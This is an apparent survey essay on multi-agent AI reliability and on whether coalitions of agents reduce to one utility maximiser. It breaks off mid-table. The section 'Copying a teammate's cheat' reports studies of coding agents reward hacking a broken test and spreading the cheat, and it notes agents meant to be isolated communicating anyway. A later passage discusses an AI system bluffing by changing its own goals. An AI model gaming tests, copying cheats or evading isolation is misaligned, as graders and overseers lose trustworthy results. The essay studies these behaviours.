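Suppose two models each accept 10% of false claims. If their errors are independent, both accept the same false claim 1% of the time. At a correlation of 0.36, this rises to 4.2%. Lowering the correlation to 0.26 reduces it to 3.3%, while keeping the correlation at 0.36 and halving each model's error rate to 5% reduces it to 2.0%.

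In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) tested 15 models and read their judgements from their internal activity. Errors had a correlation of 0.36 between models from the same family and 0.26 between models from different families. But choosing a checker from another family did little by itself in these tests. The share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and with another way of reading the judgements it rose slightly.

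Choosing models by how differently they write seems to work somewhat better. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, measured how well a program could compress two models' answers together, after allowing for their length and the characters they used. Models whose texts shared less structure gave the same wrong answer less often. Groups of five models chosen this way gave about a tenth fewer wrong answers by majority vote than equally capable groups.

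### Teams on equal budgets

Besides voting, agents in a team can divide the work and check one another. In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, a different group, led by Yubin Kim, compared a single agent with four kinds of team. *Independent* agents work alone, and a final step joins their outputs without comparing them or taking a vote. In a *centralised* team, a coordinator hands out the work and checks it. In a *decentralised* team, all the agents debate until they agree. A *hybrid* team has a coordinator, but the other agents also send some messages directly to one another.

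The researchers ran each arrangement on six sets of tasks with up to nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, which made 260 configurations. Every arrangement had the same average budget of 4,800 reasoning tokens per attempt. The changes in this table are relative to the single agent's success rate:

| Task | Single agent's success rate | Change with independent agents | Change with a central coordinator |
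|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +57% | +80.8% |
| Terminal commands | 34.4% | +1.7% | −19.2% |
| Web research | 31.8% | −35% | +0.2% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | −11% | −1.2% |
| Software repair | 52.2% | −14.9% | −3.1% |
| Planning in Minecraft | 56.8% | −70.0% | −50.3% |

The coordinator raised success in finance from 34.9% to 63.1%, while independent agents lowered success in planning from 56.8% to 17.0%. Debate improved results by 74.5% in finance, 9.2% in web research and 5.6% in office tasks, but worsened them in planning and software repair. The average change across all teams and tasks was −0.3%.

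The way the work divides explains much of the difference. In finance, one agent could study regulation and news while another read company filings and a third looked at operations, and the coordinator then combined their findings. In Minecraft, a single agent built a wall by looking up the recipe, placing the material and crafting the item. A team assigned the recipe, the inventory and the crafting to separate agents. Only the crafting was necessary, and the messages between agents used up tokens they needed for reasoning.

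Kim and colleagues also found that teams tend to bring diminishing or negative returns once a single agent succeeds more than about 45% of the time. This is at most a rule of thumb. Debate still helped on the office tasks, where a single agent succeeded 62.9% of the time, and a coordinator made results clearly worse on the terminal tasks, where a single agent succeeded only 34.4% of the time. The threshold comes from a term in the statistical model that combines the single agent's success rate with the number of agents. That term was significant in the basic analysis, but not once the researchers accounted for dependence between results from the same set of tasks.

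### What "17.2 times" measures

The best-known figures from this work are that independent agents amplify errors 17.2 times and centralised teams 4.4 times. These are estimates, based on the tokens in the agents' logs, of how much extra work coordination failures cause. They cannot be ratios of failure rates, because a single agent failed at 53.4% of the tasks, and 17.2 times that would be more than 900%. Independent agents failed at 63.0%, about 1.2 times the single agent's rate, and centralised teams at 53.7%, almost the same as the single agent.

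Teams whose members checked one another made 22.7% fewer factual errors on average than a single agent, while independent agents made 4.6% more. Agents under a coordinator left out necessary context in 8.3% of cases, compared with 15.8% to 25.2% for single agents. Hybrid teams also produced new kinds of error, such as misread messages and conflicts over who should do what, in 12.4% of cases.

The statistical model explains only a little over a third of the variation in success among configurations not used to fit it (cross-validated R² = 0.373). A simpler version that uses only the AI model's general ability, the number of tools and the number of agents already reaches 0.360. Error amplification had no significant effect of its own (p = 0.658). However, the researchers gave each arrangement a single amplification figure for all six sets of tasks, which makes the effect of amplification hard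 to separate from that of the arrangement's other features.

The model does better at ranking arrangements, picking the best one for 87% of held-out configurations. Two of the six sets had only 20 tasks per configuration, so single results there are uncertain by about 20 percentage points either way. The agents were models from 2025 or earlier, and those in a team usually ran on the same model. In 13 trials with mixed models, centralised teams scored on average 12.6 points lower than teams made up only of the stronger model. Debating teams gained 2 points, mostly because of their stronger member.

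### How one error reaches everybody

An agent that reads a colleague's mistake may build on it and pass it on. Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, model this like the spread of an infection. In each round, an agent that relies on a false claim drops it with probability δ. Each agent that relies on the claim passes it to each of its readers with probability β. If sⱼ is the probability that agent j relies on the claim, an agent that doesn't yet rely on it adopts it with probability

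1 − Π (1 − βsⱼ),

where the product runs over all the agents whose messages it reads. For groups in which everybody reads everybody, the best fit was β = 0.37. An agent that reads three colleagues who all repeat the claim then has a 1 − 0.63³ ≈ 75% chance of adopting it in one round. The three may all have got it from the same place, but the repetition works like confirmation.

A new error starts to spread if

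β × ρ(A) > δ,

where ρ(A), the *spectral radius* of the network, measures how strongly its messages feed back into it. For n agents who all read one another, it is n − 1. Suppose β is 0.1 and δ is 0.3. With three agents the left side is 0.2, so the error dies out. With five it is 0.4, so the error spreads. In this model, adding members can turn a harmless mistake into a common one. A one-way chain has no feedback and a spectral radius of zero, but an error can still travel down it from one agent to the next.

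Xie and colleagues tested six popular frameworks for building agent teams by planting a plausible but outdated notice about a data source in the first agent's instructions. In five of them, every agent ended up relying on the notice, even in some teams that included a reviewer. The fitted values of δ were 0.025 or less, so agents almost never dropped the claim unprompted. This is less surprising given that nothing in the notice showed it was out of date.

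How far an error spread depended heavily on where it started. In two frameworks with a central agent, an error that started with that agent reached every other agent. An error that started with an ordinary worker reached 9.7% of the agents in one framework and 15.9% in the other. A central agent can therefore stop a worker's mistake from spreading, but the group has little protection against the central agent's own mistakes.

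Xie and colleagues also argue that errors become harder to correct with time. A correction in the second round came after one round of work based on the error, and a correction in the sixth came after 3.9 rounds. Later corrections therefore leave more work to redo, but this doesn't show that agents resist them more. The researchers' remedy is a program that splits each message into separate claims, checks them against a record of confirmed claims and blocks any that contradict it. The program can also look up doubtful claims. It kept the error out of the final result in at least 89% of runs.

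### Copying a teammate's cheat

Agents can also pick up bad methods from one another, such as *reward hacking*, which means getting a good score by exploiting a flaw in the grading. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied this in 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. Each agent had to solve a programming problem in which one of the visible tests had a wrong expected answer, so correct code always failed it. The instructions prohibited tricks such as writing code that detects the test and returns the expected answer. An honest agent could fail the test or report that it was faulty.

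Most of the experiments used gpt-5.6-luna, an OpenAI model. When its agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then put agents into teams that shared a record of earlier submissions, where code that passed the visible tests was labelled "accepted". In the first round, when the record was still empty, 33% of the team agents cheated. They cheated more because they were told in one sentence that code which passed would be accepted. Of 68 single agents that saw this sentence, 30 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents that did not see it.

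Of the agents who saw an accepted cheat in the record, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. A note that an audit had later reversed the acceptance reduced copying from 96% to 68%. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents who then saw a cheat in the record still cheated. After a rejection, agents no longer have apparent permission to cheat, but they can still learn from the record how to pass the test.

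In networks of 256 agents, Vaid planted one that always cheated and 64 that were always honest. Each agent saw the unlabelled work of six neighbours. On the first problem, the share of the other agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% in three rounds. It was 44% among agents with a cheating neighbour and 2% among the rest. None of 3,055 agents cheated on the next problem. In a different experiment, however, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat and continued in the same conversation cheated again on a new problem, compared with 32% of those whose earlier record had been empty.

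Honest agents could slow the spread of cheating if they warned others early enough. In the networks, the cheating rate was 12% with warnings and 30% without them. In small teams, 20% of agents cheated after a warning when the record had no labels, but 82% did when the cheat was already labelled as accepted. In a test with one cheater in the record, 61 of 80 agents cheated without a warning, 12 after one warning and 2 after two.

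The agents' underlying model also mattered. In all 84 cases where Claude Opus 5.5 saw an accepted cheat, it reported the faulty test. The experiments cover only programming problems with a broken test, and in most of them Vaid planted the first cheat. But The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes similar events among research agents. They shared a library that automatically stored every accepted proof, and agents looking for good techniques found fraudulent ones.

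Keeping agents apart would prevent such copying, but agents meant to be isolated may communicate anyway. The evaluator METR reported this in August 2026, and the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* also describes it.

### When is a group more reliable than its members?

A vote is a weak way to find errors, because it can only compare opinions. The 15 models that answered questions about Colombian law almost always included one that was right, but a vote could not tell which. A check against something outside the group can do much better. Suppose an agent is right 80% of the time, and a checker accepts 95% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones. If the agent tries again after each rejection, and its attempts are independent, the share of accepted answers that are right is

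(0.8 × 0.95) / (0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.1) = 0.76/0.78 ≈ 97%.

If the checker shares many of the agent's misconceptions and accepts half of the wrong answers, the figure drops to 88%, slightly below that of three independent voters. The agent must also be able to produce a different answer. If it repeats the same mistake every time and the checker judges each attempt independently, the checker has an 88% chance of accepting the mistake within 20 tries. If the check is wrong, as in Vaid's experiments, the group learns to cheat.

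To correct its own errors without an outside check, a group needs members of similar ability that make different mistakes, and they should commit to their answers before reading one another's. Dividing the work helps if the pieces are largely separate and someone checks each piece before others build on it. A group also guards well against a member that crashes or returns nonsense, since the rest can easily outvote it, but it protects much less against a false belief that most members learned from the same data.

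Few of these conditions require separate agents. For example, a single agent can run its own code against a good set of tests. Separate agents are most useful when the work divides naturally, as in the financial tasks, where even independent agents without a coordinator did better than a single agent on the same budget.

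## Can one utility maximiser do whatever a coalition of agents does?

A single agent that organises its work differently can also get most of the benefits that groups brought in those experiments. A general argument suggests that a single agent can always match a group. If it has all the information that the group's members have, and enough computing power, it can work out what each member would say and do, and then act as the group would have.

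This argument shows that a single agent can copy the group, but not that the agent is an expected utility maximiser in any useful sense. Its designer could give it a utility function that assigns 1 to whatever the group would do and 0 to everything else, but a function of that kind can fit any behaviour, including doing nothing. A more interesting claim is that the members of a group, judging by their own goals, should want to hand their decisions to one maximiser whose utility function combines theirs. The main support for this is a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi.

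### Harsanyi's theorem

Suppose Alice and Bob have different utility functions but agree on all the probabilities, and they are choosing a policy for a machine that will act for both of them. They want the policy to be Pareto optimal. Critch and Russell (2017), in *Servant of Many Masters*, derive Harsanyi's result as a special case of their own. Every Pareto optimal policy maximises

w × (Alice's expected utility) + (1 − w) × (Bob's expected utility)

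for some fixed weight w between 0 and 1.

The proof is easiest to see on a graph that shows every policy as a point, with Alice's expected utility on the horizontal axis and Bob's on the vertical axis. The machine can choose between any two policies by tossing a coin, weighted if necessary, so every point on the straight line between two available points is also available. The available points therefore form a region without dents, and the Pareto optimal policies lie on its upper right edge. For any point on that edge, there is a straight line through it that has the whole region on one side, and the slope of that line gives the weights.

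The theorem does not determine the weight w. Alice's and Bob's utilities have no common scale, so the two of them have to settle w by bargaining. Once they agree, they need only one maximiser.

### Dividing a cake

Richard Ngo, who argues that intelligent agents are best understood as coalitions of subagents, objects to this with the example of a cake. Suppose Alice and Bob each have a utility equal to the share of the cake they get. If Alice gets x, the machine maximises

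w × x + (1 − w) × (1 − x).

The machine gives the whole cake to Alice if w is above one half and to Bob if w is below one half. If w is exactly one half, the total is 0.5 however the machine cuts the cake, so it is indifferent between divisions. Alice and Bob would each reject a machine that gave the other everything. The indifferent machine is fragile, because if 1% of any cake sent to Bob got lost on the way, it would give Alice the whole cake.

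Alice and Bob could agree to toss a coin for the cake. An expected utility maximiser never needs to randomise, but if it is indifferent between the options, it can toss a coin to break the tie. Ngo worries that whoever loses the toss has a strong incentive to back out. More generally, once Alice and Bob have merged their goals into a weighted sum, nothing in the machine protects either person's interests separately. They might also want it to value fairness, but a weighted sum of their two utilities has no separate term for that.

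Commenters replied that this depends on an unusual assumption, because for most people the first slice of cake is worth more than the last. Suppose each person's utility is the square root of their share. With equal weights, the machine maximises √x + √(1 − x), where x is Alice's share, so it now strictly prefers an equal split. Each person then gets √0.5, or about 0.71, whereas a coin toss for the whole cake gives each an expected utility of 0.5. The equal split is also much less fragile, since losing 1% of Bob's cake on the way would raise Alice's share only from 50% to about 50.3%. Changing the weights also moves the division smoothly, with Alice getting 69% when w = 0.6.

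On the graph, the upper right edge is curved in this case and straight in Ngo's. The commenters expect it to be curved for realistic agents, because such agents have more complicated preferences than wanting as much of one cake as possible.

They also defended the weighted sum for cases where utility really is proportional to cake. Suppose a coin toss each day decides whether Alice's or Bob's cake is cheaper, and the day's budget buys two cakes for that person or one for the other. A machine with equal weights always spends the whole budget on the person who is cheaper to serve, so Alice and Bob each average one cake a day. Splitting the budget equally every day would give one cake to that person and half a cake to the other, so both would be worse off in the long run, with an average of 0.75 cakes a day each.

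Ngo accepted these points but said that the approach fails once the bargaining is even slightly less idealised. The person who gets no cake today must trust the arrangement to continue tomorrow, and each must know what the other really wants. Harsanyi's theorem therefore shows which policy Alice and Bob should want if they can rely on the machine and on each other, but it doesn't show them how to get there.

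### When the parties disagree about the facts

Harsanyi's theorem also assumes that the parties have the same beliefs. Critch and Russell dropped this assumption and found that fixed weights no longer work. In their example, a cake will turn out to be red or green. Alice is 90% sure it is red, and Bob is 90% sure it is green. Neither cares about the colour, and each gets a utility of 20 from half the cake and 30 from the whole cake.

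An equal split gives Alice and Bob 20 each. Suppose the machine instead gives the whole cake to Alice if it is red and to Bob if it is green. Each then expects 0.9 × 30 = 27. Both prefer this to sharing because it is in effect a bet that each expects to win.

A machine that looks at the cake and then maximises a fixed weighted sum can't carry out this policy. Whatever the cake's colour, it gives Alice the whole cake if her weight is above 2/3, gives Bob the whole cake if her weight is below 1/3, and has them share it if her weight is in between. At exactly 1/3 or 2/3, two of these options tie, but no way of breaking the tie gives both people 27.

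Critch and Russell proved that a Pareto optimal machine must do two things. It must judge how good an action is for each person by that person's own beliefs, and it must keep changing the weights. At each step it maximises

w × P(Alice) × E(Alice) + (1 − w) × P(Bob) × E(Bob),

where E is the utility that each person would expect from the action, and P is the probability that each person's initial beliefs gave to everything the machine has observed. If the two people start with equal weights and the cake is red, the weights become 0.9 to 0.1. Alice's share of the total weight is then above 2/3, so Alice gets the whole cake, as the bet requires. If both had the same beliefs, the two probabilities would always be equal and the weights would never change, which is Harsanyi's case.

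The weights can move quickly. Suppose Alice says every day that the chance of rain is 0.9, and Bob says that it is 0.1. After one rainy day, the weights are 9 to 1. After two, they are

0.9 × 0.9 to 0.1 × 0.1, or 81 to 1.

If the machine then divided a cake between two people with square-root utilities, Bob would get about one part in 6,600.

One maximiser is still enough when Alice and Bob disagree about the facts. Critch and Russell showed that a Pareto optimal policy is also the best policy for a single agent with unusual beliefs. This agent believes that a hidden coin toss has placed it either in the world as Alice describes it, where Alice's utility counts, or in the world as Bob describes it, where Bob's does. The initial weights are its starting probabilities for the two worlds, which it updates by Bayes' rule.

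The result is less reassuring for anyone who values a coalition for its dissenting views, because the weight applies to everything Bob cares about, so he has lost influence over goals as well as forecasts. Suppose Bob also believes that a dam is about to fail, while Alice thinks that repairing it would waste money. Bob's record on the weather may have nothing to do with the dam. But if the repair would lower Alice's utility by one unit, then after two rainy days the machine will make it only if Bob expects to gain more than 81 units.

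Two dry days would restore the weights to 1 to 1, so Bob's influence can recover. A person loses all influence permanently only after giving zero probability to something that then happens. But recovery depends on the machine receiving evidence that supports Bob, and a machine that mostly follows Alice's plans may not come across any. Under Thompson sampling, a view with a weight of 1 in 82 would still determine about one action in 82. The Pareto optimal machine doesn't guarantee that view any actions because, like other maximisers, it tests an unlikely view only when the benefit of the test seems to outweigh the loss.

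The bet is also odd because Alice and Bob both expect 27, but one of them will get 30 and the other nothing. If their utilities are comparable, the total is 30, whereas sharing would have produced 40. Judging Pareto optimality by the parties' own beliefs favours the bet because each is confident, even though at least one of them must be badly mistaken.

### A committee with vetoes

Some groups behave in ways that no utility function describes, and for a time this looked like an argument for subagents. In *Why Subagents?* (2019), John Wentworth imagined a committee that can change its pizza only by unanimous vote. One member cares only about pepperoni and the other only about mushrooms. The committee won't swap a pepperoni pizza for a mushroom one, or a mushroom pizza for a pepperoni one. It isn't indifferent between them, because an indifferent committee would accept either swap.

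The committee's preferences are *incomplete*, since it neither prefers one pizza to the other nor regards them as equally good. The usual argument against irregular preferences is the *money pump*. Someone who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A would pay a little for each swap, and after three swaps would have the original item and less money. Wentworth's committee has no such circular preferences, so nobody can exploit it this way.

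Wentworth went further and argued that a committee of this kind can represent any set of preferences over finitely many options, provided the preferences contain no cycles. Each member has an ordinary utility function, and the committee accepts a change only if it makes no member worse off. The number of members needed depends on how the options relate to one another, and two are enough for the pizzas.

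Financial markets were Wentworth's main practical example. They are hard to exploit, yet a market as a whole generally has no utility function, because its choices depend on which traders are rich. Suppose peppers and mushrooms cost one dollar each. Alice spends two thirds of her money on peppers, and Bob spends one third of his. If Alice has $200 and Bob has $100, together they hold about 167 peppers. If the amounts are swapped, they hold about 133, even though prices and total wealth are the same. The market's holdings therefore depend on the history that determined who became rich.

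### The pizza contract

In 2023 Wentworth and David Lorell reversed this conclusion. The researcher Nate Soares had persuaded Wentworth that the members of such a committee would do better to sign a contract, which would turn the committee into a utility maximiser.

Wentworth and Lorell used their own pizza tastes as an example. Both like sausage best and plain cheese least. In between, Wentworth ranks pepperoni above mushroom and mushroom above anchovy, while Lorell ranks anchovy above pepperoni and pepperoni above mushroom. They swap the pizza they have for another only if both agree. Wentworth blocks a swap from mushroom to anchovy, and Lorell blocks one from anchovy to pepperoni. Both prefer pepperoni to mushroom, so the two vetoes together can block a change that both would welcome.

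No utility function fits these preferences. The committee has no preference between mushroom and anchovy, or between anchovy and pepperoni, so a utility function would have to rate all three equally. But both members prefer pepperoni to mushroom.

Suppose that on 40 evenings out of 100 they have a mushroom pizza and the only offer is anchovy. On the other 60 they have anchovy and the only offer is pepperoni. The table shows what they eat on average under different agreements:

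| Agreement | Mushroom | Anchovy | Pepperoni |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both keep their vetoes | 40 | 60 | 0 |
| Both give up their vetoes | 0 | 40 | 60 |
| Wentworth gives up the veto, and Lorell does so with a probability of 2/3 | 0 | 60 | 40 |

Lorell might refuse to give up the veto completely, because the pair would then eat anchovy less often. The agreement in the last row removes this objection. When they sign, they make one random draw that removes Lorell's veto with probability 2/3. On average they eat as much anchovy as before, and 40 mushroom pizzas become pepperoni, so both members gain.

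After the draw, the committee behaves like a single utility maximiser. If Lorell has lost the veto, the committee ranks pepperoni above anchovy and anchovy above mushroom. If Lorell still has it, the committee ranks both anchovy and pepperoni above mushroom, and can now treat the two as equally good without contradiction. Wentworth and Lorell argued that whenever a committee's preferences have troublesome gaps, some contract like this one makes every member better off. A committee that keeps accepting such contracts ends up with a utility function.

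Their argument assumes that the members agree about which offers are likely. If they don't, Lorell may think the contract gives away too much anchovy. Wentworth and Lorell suggested that bets or insurance might solve this problem, much as bets do in Critch and Russell's theorem. The example also requires the members to be far-sighted when they sign the contract but to consider only the next pizza when they vote, which Wentworth and Lorell acknowledged is odd.

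### Can a group keep its gaps and still choose well?

Elliott Thornley, a philosopher, had already argued in *There are no coherence theorems* (2023) that incomplete preferences need not put an agent at a disadvantage. Suppose someone can't choose between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album. If they were indifferent, adding a dollar to the egg would make them choose it. For most people it wouldn't, so they have a *preferential gap* between the two.

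A gap in their preferences seems to leave them open to a money pump. They start with the egg and a dollar, swap these for the album, and then swap the album for the egg alone. They had no preference against either swap, but together the swaps cost them a dollar. Thornley answers that nothing forced them to make the second swap. They can follow a policy of never choosing anything they like less than an option they have already turned down. They turned down the egg and a dollar, so they won't accept the egg alone.

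Thornley showed that this policy never requires people to act against their preferences if their strict preferences are consistent, they know which swaps are coming, and they can plan ahead. Johan Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) gives money-pump arguments for each of the standard axioms of expected utility. As Thornley points out, the arguments for the other axioms assume that preferences are complete, so they depend on the argument for completeness.

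The same reasoning applies to the pizza committee. On this view, its members' mistake was to consider only the next pizza. If they compared whole plans for the hundred evenings, they would see that the plan in the last row of the table is better for both of them than keeping their vetoes. They could adopt it without settling every other gap in their preferences.

Wentworth replied that real agents seldom know which offers will come. Thornley answered that agents need only probabilities, because they can treat each choice as a lottery over what may follow. *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (Petersen, 2023) gives a rule for choosing and proves that an agent following it never accepts a sure loss or passes up a sure gain, even when uncertain about what will happen. Under this rule, the agent considers the plans that are acceptable now and chooses any that was not clearly worse than another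 plan available earlier.

Some dispute remains about what counts as clearly worse. Suppose a coin toss decides which of two closed boxes contains the egg and which contains the album, and someone adds a dollar to the left box. The left box offers the same chances of slightly better prizes, so by a principle called Stochastic Dominance the person must prefer it. But whichever way the coin fell, the person has no preference between the boxes' actual contents, so a rival principle, Statewise Maximality, also permits choosing the right box. In *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences*, Francis and Gustafsson argue that the left box is the only rational choice. A committee of expected utility maximisers would also choose the left box, because the extra dollar raises every member's expected utility.

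Wentworth also objected that Petersen's agent might end up acting like a maximiser anyway. At the start it picks one plan arbitrarily, then behaves as if it had complete preferences that favour that plan. Petersen likens it to a hungry and thirsty mule that can't compare a bale of hay with a bucket of water. Once the mule starts walking towards the hay, anyone can predict where it will go, but this doesn't mean it preferred hay all along. If unexpected options appear later, past choices can remove some of the agent's preferential gaps, but Petersen proved that some always remain. Wentworth replied that this only means the agent's preferences become complete at the first moment instead of later. That would matter for Thornley's proposal to use preferential gaps to design AI systems that don't resist being shut down, because the proposal depends on how such a system actually behaves.

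By Harsanyi's theorem, if a committee's members share their beliefs and its plans can include coin tosses, any plan that is Pareto optimal for them also maximises some weighted sum of their utilities. One maximiser with those weights could have chosen the same plan. But it could not reproduce the committee's pattern of choices across many separate occasions, such as sometimes taking the album and sometimes the egg, whether or not the egg comes with a dollar. Thornley and Petersen have shown that an agent with this pattern need not be irrational, but not that the pattern helps an agent to explore or to recover from errors.

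### Agreements that nobody can enforce

A group can also be safe from exploitation and still do badly. *Coherent Behavior in Games* (Nau and McCardle, 1990) shows that a group of players avoids being used collectively as a money pump exactly when their choices could occur in a *correlated equilibrium*, where a mediator privately recommends an action to each player and no player can gain by ignoring the recommendation. Traffic lights work roughly this way. A driver who sees green expects the others to stop, and the drivers don't need a common destination or a shared utility function.

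But suppose Alice and Bob can each share or grab. If both share, they get 3 each. If both grab, they get 1 each. If only one grabs, that person gets 4 and the other gets nothing. Each person gets more by grabbing, whatever the other does, so the only correlated equilibrium is for both to grab. They then satisfy Nau and McCardle's standard but get only 1 each. A single maximiser that controlled both people and maximised their total would make them share and get 3 each. Its advantage here comes from that control, because neither person can choose to grab.

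Ngo thinks this is why Pareto optimality is often the wrong standard for real coalitions. If each partner in a marriage makes some of the decisions, their actions will sometimes clash, which is inefficient. They could avoid this by letting one partner decide everything while taking account of the other's wishes, but few people would trust a partner that far, because nothing would stop that partner from ignoring their wishes later. Ngo argues that countries likewise accept some of the inefficiency of democracy in return for trust.

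Members of a coalition may also gain by misreporting their utilities. Suppose a machine divides a cake between Alice and Bob to maximise the sum of their reported utilities, and both really have square-root utilities. If Bob reports double his true utility and the machine believes him, his share rises from 50% to 80%. Ngo therefore wants coalitions to use procedures that are *incentive-compatible*, meaning that each member does best by following them honestly. For example, one person can cut the cake and the other can choose a piece. If both care only about size, the cutter does best to cut equal pieces, and neither needs to know the other's utility function. A coalition could also vote or make each member responsible for one type of decision. Such procedures also give members some control over problems they didn't foresee when they made the agreement.

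These are good reasons for separate parties to keep separate powers. They apply less clearly to the parts of one artificial agent, because a designer who builds all the parts can often read their goals and stop them from breaking an agreement. They apply again if the parts learn their own goals and the designer cannot inspect them.

### Building a successor together

Two parties that don't trust each other might still be able to merge. In one proposal, which a commenter credited to Tim Freeman, they build a new agent together. Both watch the construction and check that the new agent runs the program they agreed on. They then transfer all their resources to it and shut down, so neither can break the agreement.

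Ngo replied that this works only if the parties' goals are explicit enough to write into a program. Neither party could check the goals of a neural network that nobody knows how to interpret. A party might also bluff. For example, an AI system might claim that it will get very angry if it doesn't get more cake. If it gains more from the claim than it loses by changing itself, it might change itself so that it really would get angry, and inspection would then confirm the claim. Commenters suggested that highly capable systems could infer one another's original goals from training records, or could learn to reveal their inner workings in a way that others can verify. Ngo doubted the first suggestion, because a more intelligent system is also better at deceiving.

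Ngo concluded that agents can merge easily when others can understand their goals, whether or not the agents are expected utility maximisers. Companies can merge partly because shareholder value is a fairly simple goal, and royal marriages could unite countries because a dynasty's interests were simpler than those of its subjects. One commenter warned that if agents with simple goals can join powerful coalitions more easily, people and AI systems may face pressure to simplify their own goals before they understand them.

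A merger can make errors in the goals harder to correct. When Alice and Bob shut down or give up control, any mistake in the utility functions they reported becomes part of the new agent, and there may be nobody outside it who can object. Members of a coalition who keep some control can still change their minds. Critch and Russell's theorem doesn't cover this, and they call for future models in which the people a machine serves keep some control over it.

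They also note that a contract between parties with different beliefs lasts only if the parties remain willing to uphold it after its implicit bets are settled. Bob agreed to the weather-dependent weights because he expected to win. If he loses and is left with 1/82 of the total weight, he may prefer to leave and build a separate machine. In *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, Critch warns that when negotiations fail, countries could race to build rival AI systems and have less time to make them safe. Agreements that shift the weights more slowly would give up some of the gains each side expects, but they might be easier to keep.

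### Do coalitions collapse into one agent?

Cole Wyeth, who disputes Ngo's account of agency, thinks coalitions inside an agent are unstable for a different reason. The subagents can choose one leader at random from among themselves, and the whole then acts as one utility maximiser. Wyeth expects that evolution, training or any other process that keeps improving an agent will eventually reduce most of its subagents to components of a larger machine.

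Wyeth's biological example is the Portuguese man o' war, a colony of small organisms that looks like a single jellyfish. Some members keep it afloat while others sting, digest food or reproduce, and none can survive alone. They cooperate so closely that an observer can predict the colony's behaviour without thinking about its members. Wyeth accepts that useful agents may have parts that resemble subagents, but expects those parts to serve one overall goal.

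Ngo replied that choosing a random leader is very far from Pareto optimal. In the cake example, whether this is true depends on the utility functions. With square-root utilities, a random leader who takes everything gives each person an expected 0.5, while sharing equally gives each 0.71. With utilities proportional to cake, both arrangements give 0.5, so choosing a random leader loses nothing in expectation. Ngo's reply therefore holds when the upper right edge of the graph is curved, which the commenters think is normal. But in that case Alice and Bob can also share the cake by building one maximiser of the weighted sum, so the reply rules out a selfish leader chosen at random but not a collapse into a single agent that serves both members.

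Ngo also compared coalitions to democracies. Countries often fall into dictatorship, but those that do tend to be overtaken by those that don't, so coalitions may last across a population even if individual ones fail. Another commenter thought this had been true for only a few centuries and would end once AI could replace most human workers. Neither the comparison with countries nor the one with the man o' war is strong evidence about artificial agents, because a designer can build subagents that are able to leave, strike or rebel, as citizens can, or subagents that can't survive apart, like the members of a man o' war.

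Ngo agrees that coalitions and single maximisers would behave alike if they planned well enough. The disagreement is over agents that plan much less well than that, which in Ngo's view include systems far more capable than people.

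## Do agents with limited computing power need to be made of several parts?

No real agent can compare every plan. Someone packing a bag from 30 possible items has 2³⁰, or about a billion, combinations, and each further item doubles the number. *Uncertainty and computational complexity* argues that exact expected utility maximisation is intractable because the work can grow too fast for any brain or computer. Real agents need shortcuts, and one of the most common is to divide the work among specialised parts. Ngo expects the parts of capable agents to have their own goals and bargain with one another, whereas Wyeth expects them to serve one goal.

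A single agent has other shortcuts. The agent in *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning With Limited Cognitive Load* decides how much is worth learning. It picks a learning target χ that maximises

(expected utility of acting on χ) − λ × (bits of information needed to learn χ),

where λ is the price of one bit. In the suitcase example, finding one combination among a million takes about 20 bits and raises the reward per round from 9 to 10. If λ is above 1/20, the agent doesn't bother and simply passes. This takes no separate parts, but it only limits what the agent learns. Working out which target is best can itself be hard.

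### Two watchmakers

Herbert Simon's *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962) gives a classic argument for building things from parts. Two watchmakers, Hora and Tempus, make watches of 1,000 pieces, and the telephone keeps interrupting them. Whenever one puts down an unfinished assembly, it falls apart. Tempus builds each watch in one go, while Hora builds stable subassemblies of ten pieces, joins ten of those into a larger unit, and joins ten larger units into a watch.

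Growney (1981), in *Planning for Interruptions*, works out what this costs if the chance of an interruption is 1% per piece. Tempus adds 1,000 pieces without interruption with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about once in 23,000 attempts. The average attempt lasts about 100 pieces, so each watch takes about 2.3 million steps. Hora has to complete 100 + 10 + 1 = 111 assemblies of ten pieces. About 90% of the attempts succeed, and interruptions add only about half a step to each assembly, so a watch takes

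111 × (10 + 0.53) ≈ 1,169 steps.

Tempus therefore needs about 2,000 times as long as Hora. Simon's figure was 4,000, but Saltzer (1996), in *Suggestions for classroom discussion*, reports that the computer scientist Nancy Lynch found it to be wrong by a factor of two. Simon had counted only five pieces for each of Hora's attempts, the average number lost when the telephone rings, but most attempts run to the full ten.

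Hora's subassemblies are stable, but they have no goals. They save time only because finished work doesn't have to be redone, and one person with one goal can also avoid redoing work. Growney describes an executive who needs three uninterrupted hours to draft a report but is interrupted every half hour on average. If every interruption means starting again, the executive will waste about 740 hours. The executive could instead spend an undisturbed hour planning how to divide the report into six half-hour pieces, and interruptions would then waste only about three and a half hours.

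### Parts that pull against each other

Livnat and Pippenger (2006) make a stronger case for parts with goals in *An optimal brain can be composed of conflicting agents*. They analysed decision-making systems mathematically and found that, under natural physiological limits, the best possible system can contain "selfish" agents in conflict with one another, even though the whole system has a single purpose. This is surprising because conflict inside a mind looks wasteful, so one would expect evolution to remove it.

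For example, suppose an animal must decide whether to leave its burrow. The food outside is worth 2 or 10, and the harm from predators is 3 or 5, with all four combinations equally likely. One part of the brain senses only the food and another senses only the danger. Each sends a number to a very simple third part, which adds them and makes the animal go out if the total is positive.

Suppose each part reports its best estimate of the animal's overall gain. The food part then subtracts the average harm, 4, from the food it senses, and the danger part subtracts the harm it senses from the average amount of food, 6. Suppose instead that the food part reports only the food it senses, and the danger part reports only the harm it senses, as a negative number.

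| Food | Harm | True gain from going out | Total if both parts estimate the overall gain | Total if each part reports only its own concern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
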